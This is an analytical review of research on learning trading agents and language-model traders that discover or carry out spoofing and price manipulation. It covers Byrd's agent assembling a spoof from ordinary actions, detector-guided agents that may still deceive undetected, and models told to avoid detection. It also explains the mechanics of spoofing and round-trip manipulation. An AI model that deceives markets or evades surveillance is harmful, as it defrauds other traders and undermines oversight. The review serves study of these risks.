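Traders can protect themselves without waiting for an exchange to change its rules. Wang and colleagues tested a version of the book-reading strategy that ignores all orders at one chosen price level. Without spoofing, ignoring the second-best prices hardly reduced profits, while ignoring the best prices lowered a book-reading trader's average profit from about 655 to 645 in one market. With spoofing, the false orders barely affected traders who ignored the right level. However, traders using this defence have to know where false orders are likely to be.

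Surveillance is meant to catch spoofers without changing the market's rules. Fabre and Challet's program can check an order in under 100 microseconds, fast enough for live use. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) proposes a detector that examines several price levels at once, because spoofers often spread their orders across them. But few confirmed cases are available to train such programs, and false alarms waste investigators' time. Flagging 31% of large orders would have given investigators about 2.7 million bitcoin orders to examine in four days. Manipulators can also adapt to detectors.

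Spoofing is easier to detect when investigators know traders' identities, because they can match a cancelled order with the same trader's trade on the other side. South Korea requires high-frequency algorithmic traders to register and gives each one an identifier code, according to the Financial Services Commission's *SFC Imposes Penalty Surcharge on Overseas-based Financial Investment Entity for Market Disturbance* (2023). Investigators may still need data from more than one market. In Fabre and Challet's model, large bitcoin orders also affected the predicted price of ether, another cryptocurrency, so a spoofer could place false orders in one market and trade in the other.

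The threat of punishment seems to deter people. Besides the drop after SEC announcements, Brogaard and colleagues found that spoofing fell in US-listed shares, relative to shares listed only in Canada, after the US Senate passed the Dodd-Frank Act in May 2010. The act banned spoofing in futures markets and tightened the rules on manipulating shares. However, their data begin less than three weeks before the vote, which is a short period for comparison. A learning algorithm would not respond to such news unless its developers changed its training, for instance by adding a penalty for spoofing to its reward.

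## Experiments in which learning agents discovered spoofing

In small simulated markets, some learning agents have chosen spoofing from a list of ready-made strategies, and others have assembled a spoof from ordinary actions such as buying, bidding and cancelling. No published study documents an agent that taught itself to spoof in a real market, where conditions are less favourable than in the simulations.

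### Choosing from a list

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who wants to build up holdings in two futures contracts while prices are rising. Each combination of holdings is a square on a grid with two rows and three columns. Buying the first contract moves the trader up, buying the second moves the trader right, and the target is the top right corner. The top middle square is out of reach at first because too few people are selling the second contract. An honest trader in the top left corner has to go around it in four trades: sell the first contract, buy the second twice, and buy the first back.

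The trader has nine possible actions: four honest trades, a manipulative version of each, and doing nothing. A manipulative purchase uses a spoof to get a better price. In the model this moves the obstacle to the bottom row, so the trader reaches the target in two trades. When honest and manipulative trades cost the same, manipulation was among the best actions in most squares. It disappeared from the best policy when the researchers raised the cost of each manipulative trade from 1 to 4.53 to represent a fine. Making manipulation unreliable worked less well, since some manipulative trades were still optimal when they moved the obstacle only 10% of the time.

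Despite the paper's title, this agent did not discover manipulation, because the researchers supplied the manipulative trades and assumed that they work. They then calculated the best policy by value iteration, which uses known rewards and probabilities instead of trial and error. They also chose the grid, and write that manipulation might not be optimal on other grids. The model does show that a profit-maximising agent will use a profitable manipulation it has been given unless the expected fine is large enough. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) makes the same distinction between a manipulation that a model assumes and one that an agent learns.

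### Assembling a spoof from ordinary actions

In *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), a trading agent learned to spoof although Byrd gave it no manipulative actions. The simulated market had 500 zero-intelligence traders, who place random orders around a private estimate of the share's value, and 500 value traders, who buy when the price is below their estimate and sell when it is above. It also had ten high-frequency traders, who predict the next price move from the imbalance between buy and sell orders. A false order can directly mislead only these ten.

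The agent used Q-learning, the table-based method described earlier, and had six actions. Each has an ordinary use in trading, but the agent could combine them to spoof.

| Action | Ordinary purpose | Purpose in a spoof |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at once | Open a position | Get shares to sell later |
| Bid slightly below the current price | Buy more cheaply | Show false demand |
| Cancel the bid and place a new one | Follow the market | Keep the false bid near the best price |
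| Sell all shares | Close the position | Sell at the inflated price |
| Cancel all open orders | Change plans | Remove the false demand |
| Do nothing | Wait | Wait for others to raise their bids |

The agent's state consisted of up to seven yes-or-no facts: whether it held shares, whether it had bought them cheaply, whether the price now looked low enough to buy, whether selling would meet its profit target, whether its loss had reached a limit, whether it had unfilled orders, and whether the market had moved since it placed them. None described other traders' orders. The reward was the profit or loss in dollars whenever the agent sold its shares, minus a small fee for each message to the exchange. Each version of the agent trained for ten simulated market days and then traded for ten more, and Byrd repeated this ten times.

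To judge whether an agent was spoofing, Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand, let it trade in the same market, and then trained a neural network to distinguish its activity from that of other traders. The network scores 20 consecutive actions by one trader from 0 to 1, where 1 means they look like spoofing. It was trained on 2.6 million such sequences, 3.2% of them from the spoofing program. On sequences it had not trained on, the chosen network raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoof.

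### Who gained and who lost

The table shows average daily results. The last column covers only the nine slower imbalance traders; Byrd reports the one closest to the exchange separately.

| Program | Its profit | Detector score | Result for each slower imbalance trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest policy | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofing policy | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
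| Learning agent unable to spoof | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unconstrained learning agent, 1,500-share bids | $120,997 | 0.755 (average for all bid sizes) | −$546,697 |
| Agent guided by reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Agent guided by action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The agent in the third row could only buy at once, sell or do nothing. A learning agent with all six actions made about 300 times as much. Its profit depended on the size of its bids below the market price. The daily average was $23,644 with bids of 750 shares, peaked with bids of 1,500 and fell to $61,764 with bids of 2,500. On rare days the agent lost very large amounts, probably because someone had filled its false bids.

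The agent's profit came from the imbalance traders, but it was only a small part of what they lost. With 1,500-share bids, the ten imbalance traders together lost about $5 million a day, and the agent made 2.4% of that. Nearly all the rest went to other traders. Each zero-intelligence trader gained $7,732 and each value trader $2,068, most likely by selling to imbalance traders who were paying too much. Byrd suggests instead that these traders gained because the imbalance traders could no longer exploit them. But the imbalance traders were already losing about $13,900 a day as a group when the agent could not spoof, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

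### Training an agent not to spoof

Byrd then used the detector to steer the agent away from spoofing, in two ways. The first, reward shaping, reduces the reward for a profitable sale if the agent's last 20 actions look like spoofing:

r′ = r × (1 − D)

Here r is the original reward and D is the detector's score. A sale that earns $1,000 after a sequence with a score of 0.9 counts as only $100, so the table entries for the actions that led to it rise much less.

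The second method, action reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Without guidance, it picks each action with a probability that grows with its table entry:

probability of action a = exp(Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(Q(s, j)) over all actions j

With guidance, the detector scores each candidate action as if the agent had just added it to its previous 19. Each table entry is then multiplied by one minus that score:

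probability of action a = exp(Q(s, a) × [1 − D(a)]) / sum of exp(Q(s, j) × [1 − D(j)]) over all actions j

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's table has an entry of 3 for placing a false bid and 2 for doing nothing. The agent would normally place the bid 73% of the time. If the detector scores the bid 0.9 and doing nothing 0, the bid's entry counts as 0.3 and its probability drops to 15%. The formula has the wrong effect on negative entries, because multiplying −2 by 0.1 gives −0.2, which makes a suspicious action more likely. Reranking also leaves the profits from spoofing in the table, so the detector has to stay on for as long as the agent trades.

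Byrd concludes that the guided agents earn good profits without learning to spoof. Their scores are far lower, and they avoided the unconstrained agent's disastrous days. But the imbalance traders still lost about $85,000 each per day when a guided agent was in the market, nearly 50 times what they lost when the agent was unable to spoof. The guided agents' profits were also about 50 times higher than those of the agent that was unable to spoof. These profits are hard to explain if the guided agents had stopped misleading the imbalance traders. The agents may have spoofed obviously for short spells among many innocent sequences and still averaged a score of 0.043. They may also have found a form of deception that the detector doesn't recognise.

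### How strong the result is

The agent's actions were well suited to spoofing. Before any training, Byrd checked that a hand-written spoofing policy could make money with the same states and actions. One action, replacing a bid after the market moves, lets a spoofer keep a false order close to the best price. The agent also had little to search through, since seven yes-or-no facts and six actions make at most 768 table entries. This setup made spoofing easy to discover, but the abilities it relied on are common, because almost any algorithm that trades with limit orders can place, move and cancel them. Taking these abilities away stopped the spoofing, but it would also stop an agent from making markets.

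A bigger problem is that the victims never adapt. Each imbalance trader loses half a million dollars a day and follows the same fixed rule the next day. A real firm would switch such an algorithm off within hours. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues described earlier, false orders raised a spoofer's profit by only 2% to 9%. The agent in Byrd's market was also much faster than the imbalance traders. Its messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, whereas the quickest imbalance trader's took at least 21 microseconds, over 600 times as long. Quick reactions help a spoofer. Gu and colleagues found that a spoofer that updated its orders about three times as often earned 13% to 35% more, partly because fewer of its false orders traded.

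The detector was trained on only one spoofer, a program that Byrd wrote. That program was also easy to detect. A network given only the type of each of the 20 actions (new order or cancellation), without prices, sizes or directions, still caught 99.9% of its sequences. On a real exchange, market makers cancel most of their orders, so such a simple clue would flag many innocent firms. The detector's score therefore measures how closely an agent's orders resemble those of Byrd's program.

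This hardly matters for the unconstrained agent, because other evidence points the same way. It made far more than any honest program, its profit depended heavily on the size of bids that it seldom placed in order to buy, and the traders who read the order book suffered the losses. The learned policy would have settled the question, but the paper does not print it. The claim that the guided agents do not spoof has much weaker support, since it rests on the detector alone and the losses contradict it.

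### Later work with learning agents

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) overstates the evidence when it says studies have shown that spoofing by agents "arises often". At least two of the studies it relies on started with spoofing that researchers had supplied. The liquidity study by Gu and colleagues had the false order built in, and Wang and Wellman's study adapted a known spoofing strategy to get past detectors. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), that strategy could evade detectors as they improved, but it became less effective as spoofing.

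Byrd's experiment remains the clearest case of an agent constructing a spoof by itself, although Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas have studied when a learning market maker will begin to spoof. Learning agents have also found other manipulations in simulated markets. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) reports an agent that learned to slant social-media posts, which increased its average profit by 50%.

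### Language models as traders

Unlike a Q-learning agent, a language model has been trained on text about spoofing, so it could use the tactic without having to discover it, and it could also recognise it as illegal. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 simulated trading sessions. The model had to either buy 40 units cheaply or make a market while keeping its inventory within 30 units. Once a minute for twelve minutes, it received the order book and a record of its own trades, then sent new orders. In about two thirds of the sessions, prices reacted to imbalances in the order book, which spoofing requires.

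None of the sessions set off an alert for spoofing or layering. The only alerts were for self-matches, in which a new order trades against an older one from the same account. When no check blocked such orders, Sonnet traded against itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, and in 2 of 30 when the instructions included a sentence about proper conduct. This looks like carelessness, though self-matching can be a form of manipulation. In a separate test, Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to design a schedule of false orders that would escape surveillance. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead.

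These results are reassuring about the two models as sold, but they are much weaker evidence about learning, because nobody trained the models on their trading profits. Each session allowed only about a dozen decisions, and the next one started afresh. The alert rules also target fairly large or layered orders, so they could have missed a small false order. If a firm fine-tuned a language model with profit as the reward, the experiment would be closer to Byrd's, and the model might become more likely to spoof.

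Language models break trading rules in other tests. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had several models trade under limits on price moves, short selling and resale, and told some to maximise profit or to avoid detection. The share of submitted orders that broke a rule was 8.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable and 11.8% for Kimi K3. Some of these breaches were probably mistakes, since the models didn't always see the figures they needed to check a rule. Prices followed a path fixed in advance and there was no order book, so a false order would have affected no one and the test could not have produced spoofing.

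In *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), language-model agents launched an asset, promoted it and sold their holdings, in something like a pump-and-dump. But the researchers had assigned the roles and the sequence of steps beforehand, so the experiment, like the grid model of 2015, shows that agents can carry out a manipulation they have been given.

### What would have to be true in a real market

Language-model agents already trade with real money, but the largest record of their trading can't show whether they discover spoofing. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed 3,505 accounts that traded small cryptocurrencies for three weeks. These accounts traded with shared pools of assets, which have no order book where they could place false orders. The paper's second group of agents traded mostly with play money, so hardly any of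 their orders could have influenced another trader.

An agent can learn to spoof only if other traders respond to its orders while it is learning. Many developers test strategies by replaying old market data, in which no one responds to the strategy's orders. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, compared the two situations using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most profitable strategies. The algorithm learned to manipulate the market through executed trades when those trades moved the simulated price, but not when it trained on fixed prices. The paper reports only one full run, but the reason for the difference is simple enough that it should apply to spoofing too. The simulator in which Royal Bank of Canada trains Aiden could teach spoofing only if its designers have made the other traders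 react to waiting orders.

The reaction also has to be large enough for the agent to notice. Nandi and colleagues measured it in ABIDES, the simulator that Byrd used, but with its standard population of 1,116 traders. False orders placed just behind the best price moved the midpoint by about 10% of the half-spread after one second and about 50% after five. Orders six times as large had roughly the same effect. Some of the effect may have come from the false orders being filled rather than from traders reacting to the order book. When the researchers ran a complete scripted spoof in this market, they found no measurable gain, but profits varied so much between runs that they could have missed a gain of less than about two cents a share.

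A learning agent would face the same noise. In Byrd's market, spoofing earned more than $100,000 a day, and the agent discovered it within ten days of training. Where the gain is a fraction of a cent per share, an agent might need a huge number of trials to distinguish the value of a false order from luck. A firm that trades all day in hundreds of assets could provide that many. But if the agent learned in the live market, its early attempts would be real orders, which other traders could fill and the exchange's surveillance could detect.

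## When spoofing is the most profitable policy for a market maker

Byrd's agent discovered spoofing in a simulated market whose other traders reacted strongly to false orders. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) asked whether spoofing would also be profitable in real order books. They worked out a market maker's best policy mathematically, using Nasdaq data on six shares. For every share, the best policy included spoofing if the market maker was not too averse to holding inventory, although none of its possible actions was itself a spoof. The main doubt is whether a real market would respond to large orders as the model assumes.

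### The decision problem

The model runs in steps of five seconds, one second or half a second. At each step the algorithm receives its inventory and the state of the order book. The book is "buy-heavy" if the volume imbalance is above 1/3, which means that more than twice as many shares wait at the best bid as at the best ask. It is "sell-heavy" if the imbalance is below −1/3, and "neutral" in between. The algorithm then picks one of seven actions:

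- bid for one share at the best bid, or offer one at the best ask
- place a large limit order at the best bid, or at the best ask
- buy or sell one share at once with a market order
- do nothing

Limit orders that have not traded expire before the next step, so the algorithm needs no separate action for cancelling. At most one share of a large order can trade. A large bid always makes the book buy-heavy at the next step, and a large offer always makes it sell-heavy. After any other action, the book changes state as often as it did in the data. The reward for each step is

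reward = trading gain − α × (inventory after the step)²

A limit order that trades gains half the spread because it buys below the midpoint or sells above it, while a market order loses half the spread. The midpoint is equally likely to rise or fall, so holding shares earns nothing on average. The reward also includes a penalty for inventory, scaled by the inventory aversion parameter α. The penalty grows with the square of the inventory, so it is 16 times as large for four shares as for one.

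Cartea and colleagues define spoofing, without reference to intent, as a large limit order followed at the next step by a limit order of any size on the opposite side.

In the market maker's problem, which has a finite number of states and actions, one fixed rule does at least as well as any more complicated strategy. Standard methods can calculate that rule directly, so the main result did not require training an algorithm. Q-learning also reaches the rule if it tries every action often enough in every state. If the best rule includes spoofing, every algorithm that finds it will spoof. A neural network trained on limited data is not guaranteed to find the best rule and may settle on a worse one, with or without spoofing.

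### An honest sale and a spoofed one

The data cover April 2023 and the shares of Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla. Traders sent 0.525 market orders a second to buy Apple when its book was buy-heavy, 0.176 when it was neutral and 0.060 when it was sell-heavy. To see what this meant for limit orders, Cartea and colleagues added imaginary one-share orders to the back of the queue in the recorded data and checked whether they would have traded. These are Apple's chances of a fill within one second:

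| Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell order at the best ask | 10.5% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| Buy order at the best bid | 22.0% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

Suppose a market maker holds one Apple share and the order book is neutral. Half of Apple's average spread was 0.58 cents. The table below compares three plans for the next two seconds.

| Plan | Chance of a fill, first second | Chance of a fill, second second | Expected gain | Expected penalty |
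|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the share, and again if it hasn't sold | 12.9% | 13.9% | 0.146 cents | 1.62α |
| Small bid, then offer one share | 15.0% | 13.9% | 0.168 cents | 2.72α |
| Large bid, then offer one share (a spoof) | 15.0% | 19.1% | 0.199 cents | 2.65α |

The 13.9% is an average over the states the book may have reached by itself after one second. The spoof's expected gain is (0.150 + 0.191) × 0.58 = 0.199 cents.

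The spoof is less likely than the honest plan to sell a share within the two seconds (19.1% versus 24.9%) because the spoofer spends the first second bidding. It still earns more because the spoofer has two chances to gain half the spread. The small bid in the second plan gives the trader the same two chances, so tilting the book adds only 0.031 cents.

The spoof also leaves the market maker with more inventory on average. It beats the honest sale in this example when α is below about 0.05 cents. Cartea and colleagues use α values of 0.001 and 0.01 cents in their simulations.

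### The conditions for spoofing

Let A be the chance that a sell order at the best ask trades within one step, and B the chance that a buy order at the best bid does. The 2023 paper gives these conditions:

A(sell-heavy) < A(neutral) < A(buy-heavy)

B(buy-heavy) < B(neutral) < B(sell-heavy)

B(buy-heavy) < A(buy-heavy)

A(sell-heavy) < B(sell-heavy)

As the book tilts towards buyers, limit orders to sell trade more easily and limit orders to buy trade less easily. Sell orders trade more easily than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and the reverse is true in a sell-heavy one.

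Suppose a market maker holds shares in a sell-heavy book. A bid is more likely to trade than an offer, so bidding is attractive if α is low, even though it may add to the inventory. A large bid also turns the book buy-heavy, which makes selling the better next move, and the bid and the sale together are a spoof. The same reasoning, with the sides swapped, applies to a market maker with negative inventory in a buy-heavy book. According to the paper's main theorem, whenever the conditions hold, there is a range of α for which the best policy spoofs in both situations, and also in a neutral book with either positive or negative inventory.

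All six shares meet the conditions at all three step lengths, with one trivial exception. With one-second steps, a Tesla bid was 0.01 percentage points more likely to trade in a buy-heavy book than in a neutral one.

The first version of this work assumed that a large bid beats a small one for some values of α. A later version, in García Arenas's doctoral thesis *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (2025), drops this assumption but adds the condition that A(buy-heavy) and B(sell-heavy) be close to each other. If one were much higher, the market maker might prefer to keep the book in that state instead of tilting it back and forth.

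The thesis reports that only Microsoft at half a second fails the new condition, but Apple at half a second and Microsoft at one second also fail when the stricter formula is applied to the thesis's own figures. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and solving the model for these three cases with α close to zero still gives a policy that spoofs constantly, by alternating large bids with large offers.

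As α, the market maker's aversion to inventory, rises, the best action when it holds shares shifts from bidding to offering and finally to selling immediately with a market order. With a low α, the market maker keeps trading in both directions to collect the spread, and spoofing helps it do so. A market maker with a high α won't risk a fill that adds to its inventory.

A wider spread makes spoofing worthwhile at higher values of α. All trading gains in the model are multiples of the spread, so only the ratio of α to the spread matters. If the spread halves and the fill chances stay the same, the highest α at which spoofing is worthwhile also halves. With no spread, spoofing is never worthwhile. This agrees with the Canadian data described earlier, in which attempted spoofing generally increased with the effective spread.

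### When the market maker wants the large order to trade

A spoofer normally hopes that nobody fills the false order. Cartea and colleagues tested whether this held for their market maker by comparing its expected future reward after a fill with that after no fill. In their example, the market maker holds two shares, faces a sell-heavy book and places a large bid, with time steps of five seconds. For Amazon, spoofing was the best policy only at values of α where a fill gave the higher expected reward. For Cisco, a fill gave the higher reward at low values of α, but no fill did at some higher values.

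The spoof can therefore serve two purposes. It can help the market maker sell off inventory, in which case a fill on the large bid is counterproductive because it adds inventory. It can also allow a quick round trip, in which the market maker buys a share through the large bid and resells it while the book is still buy-heavy.

How easily orders fill helps explain why Amazon and Cisco differ. Amazon orders fill so easily that, when the book starts out sell-heavy, two honest attempts to sell succeed about 69% of the time. Using the first step to place a large bid and then offering a share succeeds only 57% of the time, so the spoof is worthwhile only for the extra purchase. For Cisco, the figures are 15% and 18%, so the spoof does help to sell.

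In slides for a 2024 talk, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, changed their terms, calling the whole pattern "quote-based manipulation" and keeping "spoofing" for cases where the market maker would prefer not to be filled. They point out that the US definition of spoofing, which requires an intent to cancel before execution, does not cover other quote-based manipulation.

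García Arenas argues that the round trip is not ordinary market making, because in the model a large order is no more likely to trade than a small one and never trades more than one share. The only reason to make it large is its effect on the book, so the order would fail Perdue's test of economic purpose. This argument is convincing within the model but hard to apply to a real exchange, where somebody who wants 600 shares has an ordinary reason to bid for 600.

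### Two learning market makers

Cartea and colleagues also let two market makers trade in the same book. One had an α of 0.01 cents, and the other had an α of 0.001 cents, making it less averse to inventory. Large orders on opposite sides cancel each other out, and neither algorithm receives the other's inventory as an input. In the first version, each used the policy that would be best if it were alone. In the second, both started from those policies and continued Q-learning in the shared market until neither had changed its policy for 100,000 steps.

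The table gives the average number of spoofs in 50 one-second steps for Cisco.

| Starting inventory | Market maker | Alone | Together, trained separately | Together, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both zero | More averse | 33.0 | 37.1 | 20.1 |
| Both zero | Less averse | 36.5 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| Both 4 | More averse | 13.9 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Both 4 | Less averse | 11.6 | 12.6 | 13.0 |
| 4 and −4 | More averse | 13.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
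| 4 and −4 | Less averse | 10.4 | 18.5 | 10.8 |

The "alone" column does not follow the paper's headings because they seem to be wrong. As printed, the more averse market maker spoofs 13.7 times in one column and 11.6 times in another, although it starts with four shares and trades alone in both. Grouping the figures by market maker removes such contradictions for all six shares.

The correction changes one of the paper's conclusions. Cartea and colleagues write that when two separately trained market makers each start with four shares, the more averse one spoofs as often as it would alone but disrupts the other, which spoofs much less. In the regrouped figures, both spoof slightly more than they would alone in nearly every such case, because each can use a tilt the other has created.

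After training together, the more averse market maker spoofed less and left the other to unbalance the order book. With Cisco stock, it stopped spoofing entirely when its initial inventory was four shares. The paper calls this coordination, and like the collusion among learning speculators covered later, it needs no communication. It would also make surveillance harder. Investigators usually look for a firm that cancels a large order and trades on the other side, but here one firm could place the large order while another made the profitable trade.

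Algorithms would be unlikely to learn to spoof entirely in a live market. Both algorithms took random actions with a probability that fell slowly and would still be 37% after 100,000 one-second steps, or more than four trading days.

### Would a real market respond this way?

The model's large bid has already expired when the market maker offers its share, so the book is still buy-heavy only if other traders have added bids. As evidence that they do, Cartea and colleagues show that more buy than sell limit orders arrive in buy-heavy books, but cancellations and trades also change the balance. Counting those, and if the recorded orders were all at the best prices, a buy-heavy Apple book gained about 28 shares a second at the best bid and 82 at the best ask, so it was drifting back towards balance. A neutral Apple book has roughly 600 shares on each side, and other traders would have to add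 bids for more than 600 shares within a second to replace the false order. This is a weakness of the model's timing more than of spoofing itself, since a real spoofer can leave the false order in place while selling.

Later in the paper, the large order sometimes fails to tilt the book, but the main result still holds if the order works often enough. For Apple at one second, the paper's condition requires a success rate above 60%. For Cisco it requires one above 94%, because its book rarely swings from one side to the other by itself.

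The model also assumes that other traders never adapt. Its fill probabilities come from order books that were mostly tilted by genuine orders. A market maker that spoofs Cisco 33 times in 50 seconds would give other traders good reason to stop trusting the book. García Arenas acknowledges that the probabilities may change in response and that the market may or may not settle afterwards. Williams and Skrzypacz's model suggests that spoofing would become less profitable but not disappear. The thesis tests several other changes, including a price trend, orders at three price levels and large orders that can trade two shares. The algorithm still manipulates the book in all of these tests, but they also keep other traders' reactions fixed.

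The limit on how much of a large order can trade hides most of the spoofer's risk. An order at the back of the queue often trades because sellers have filled all the orders ahead of it, and the price then tends to fall. Suppose the market maker bids for 620 Apple shares to tilt the book so that it can sell 100. If all 620 trade and the midpoint drops by one cent, it loses about $2.60. The tilt earns about 3 cents per attempt on 100 shares, so one such loss would cancel the gains from more than 80 spoofs.

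### Adding a fine

The reward in the 2023 model includes no fine. In the Apple example, an expected fine of just over 0.03 cents per share offered would cancel the benefit of tilting the book.

*Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models an investor who has to sell a large holding and gives that investor the option of placing false bids. The investor weighs the extra revenue from spoofing against the expected fine. As the fine rises, the investor spoofs less, and stops altogether if the fine is large enough.

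In one simulation, the investor sells 9,000 Intel shares in five minutes, in 30 lots of 300. Without spoofing, the investor sells 24 lots with market orders and 6 with limit orders. With spoofing and no fine, the investor sells 15 lots with market orders and 24 with limit orders, and accidentally buys 9 lots when its false bids are filled. Spoofing raises average revenue by $3,639, or about 40 cents a share.

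This is more than a thousand times the gain per share in the Apple example, mainly because false bids also raise the price in the 2020 model. By the end, Intel trades about 52 cents higher than it would have without them. Using fewer market orders and earning the spread on the accidental purchases together account for only about $54 of the extra revenue. The model bases its price trend on ordinary buy-heavy order books, which often contain real buyers, so it probably overstates how much false bids raise the price. The 2023 model more conservatively assumes that large orders have no effect on the price.

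The investor in the 2020 model knows about the fine and chooses whether to risk it. With a learning algorithm, the firm would have to subtract an estimated fine from its reward whenever it spoofed during training, because a regulator's penalty years later would come too late to change what the algorithm learned. Spoofs would be easy to identify in the 2023 model, where any large order followed by an order on the other side counts as one. On a real exchange, the same rule would also penalize an honest market maker that bids for 600 shares and offers some for sale a second later.

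## Learning to move prices with real trades

A fine for false orders would not deter an agent that moves prices with real trades. But selling tends to undo the effect of buying on the price, so a trader who buys 1,000 shares and then sells them usually loses the spread. The trades can still be profitable if buying moves the price more than selling does, if other traders join in, or if the trader owns a contract that gains from the new price. Learning programs have found profitable strategies of all three kinds in simulated markets.

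### Why the shape of price impact matters

In 2004 the economists Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl defined price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit, where a round trip is a series of trades that starts and ends with no inventory. The definition does not depend on the trader's intent. It is meant for models in which the price has no trend of its own, so an expected profit can come only from the trader's effect on the price.

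Whether such a round trip exists depends on how price impact grows with the size of a trade. Suppose that buying one share permanently raises the price by one cent, and that a trader buys ten shares one at a time. The price rises by ten cents, and the trader pays on average at most 5.5 cents above the starting price. If impact is linear, selling all ten at once lowers the price by ten cents. The trader receives on average about five cents above the starting price and gains nothing.

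Now suppose that impact is concave, meaning that a trade ten times as large moves the price less than ten times as much. If selling ten shares lowers the price by only three cents, the trader sells each share for at least seven cents above the starting price and makes a profit of at least 1.5 cents a share before other costs.

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, published in July 2026, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo put this into a model with 21 steps. At step t the trader buys an amount v, or sells if v is negative. The trade changes the price permanently by f(v), and random noise moves it as well. The trader also pays a temporary impact of κ × v per unit, which later trades do not feel. The expected profit of a round trip is

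expected profit = −[ sum of f(v at step t) × (all later trades) + κ × sum of v² ]

In a round trip, all later trades together must cancel the inventory q that the trader holds after step t. The formula therefore simplifies to

expected profit = sum of f(v) × q − κ × sum of v²

Each trade's permanent impact changes the value of the inventory the trader then holds, and temporary impact is a cost on every trade.

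With linear impact, f(v) = θ × v, and the first sum becomes θ times the sum of v × q. For each step, v × q equals half of (q² − previous q² + v²). The inventory terms cancel when added up, because the trader starts and ends with nothing, and this leaves

expected profit = (θ/2 − κ) × sum of v²

Tsaknaki and her co-authors set θ to 0.0001 and κ to 0.0003, so the bracket is −0.00025. Every round trip loses money, and larger trades lose more. (If κ were below θ/2, the formula would show a profit even with linear impact, but only because the model leaves a trade's own permanent impact out of the price the trader pays.)

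The concave version is f(v) = θ × v^0.1 for purchases, with the opposite sign for sales. A trade six times as large then moves the price only 20% more. The best strategy with one speed for buying and another for selling is to buy slowly for 18 steps and sell quickly for three.

| | Buying | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 18 | 3 |
| Units per step | 0.1836 | 1.1014 |
| Permanent price change per step | +0.0000844 | −0.0001010 |
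| Total permanent price change | +0.00152 | −0.00030 |
| Average trade price, relative to the start | +0.00077 | +0.00109 |

The trader gains about 0.000315 on each of 3.304 units, or 0.00104 in total. With linear impact, the same trades would lose 0.00106. Tsaknaki and her co-authors call the profitable version pump-and-dump, although it involves no false news. Selling slowly and buying back quickly would earn just as much.

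The profit depends heavily on the exponent of 0.1, which makes impact almost independent of trade size. If the exponent is 0.5, the best two-speed strategy earns only about 5% as much. The paper bases its assumption on studies that found concave impact, but these mostly measured how prices react immediately to single trades. The strategy requires permanent impact to be concave, which evidence about immediate reactions doesn't establish.

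### Can a learning agent find the round trip?

A trader in a real market would not know θ, κ or the exponent. Tsaknaki and her co-authors compared two ways of coping with this. In the first, a program is given the correct formulas, estimates the three numbers from either 500 or 5,000 simulated metaorders, and computes the most profitable round trip.

The second method is a reinforcement-learning agent that receives only its inventory, the time step and the price. One neural network chooses how much to trade, and another estimates the future reward from that choice. The agent trained on 500 simulated round trips. Each method then traded in 1,000 new simulations at three levels of volatility, which is the size of the random price moves at each step. The table gives average profits in units of 0.0001, so the profit from the round trip worked out above would appear as about 10.

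| Method | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-speed strategy, true numbers known | 13* | 14 | 32 |
| General optimiser, true numbers known | 23* | 25 | 48 |
| Optimiser fitted on 500 metaorders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Optimiser fitted on 5,000 metaorders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Reinforcement-learning agent, 500 round trips | 5* | 5* | 11 |

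An asterisk marks an average profit significantly above zero at the 5% level. The rows for the fitted optimisers have no asterisks because Tsaknaki and her co-authors repeated the whole procedure 100 times and tested each repetition separately.

The agent easily beat the optimiser fitted on the same amount of data. The optimiser's huge losses probably come from a few bad estimates. If it underestimates temporary impact, it may recommend trading near the limit of 15 units a step, which would cost up to 1.4 in temporary impact for a profit of 0.001. At the intermediate volatility, the agent also beat the optimiser with ten times as much data. The paper counts that optimiser as profitable too, but its result differed significantly from zero in only 5% of the repetitions, as chance would produce. At the lowest volatility, the optimiser with 5,000 metaorders earned more than the agent.

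At the highest volatility, which was derived from Microsoft shares, no method made a significant profit. The agent still seems to have learned much the same strategy at all three volatility levels, with the noise only making its profit harder to detect. The spread of its results grows almost exactly in proportion to volatility, as it would if the agent traded the same amounts each time. The paper's abstract instead concludes that no method could identify the manipulation. Even the two-speed strategy, with the true numbers known, would need more than 75,000 round trips at the highest volatility before its average profit could be clearly distinguished from luck.

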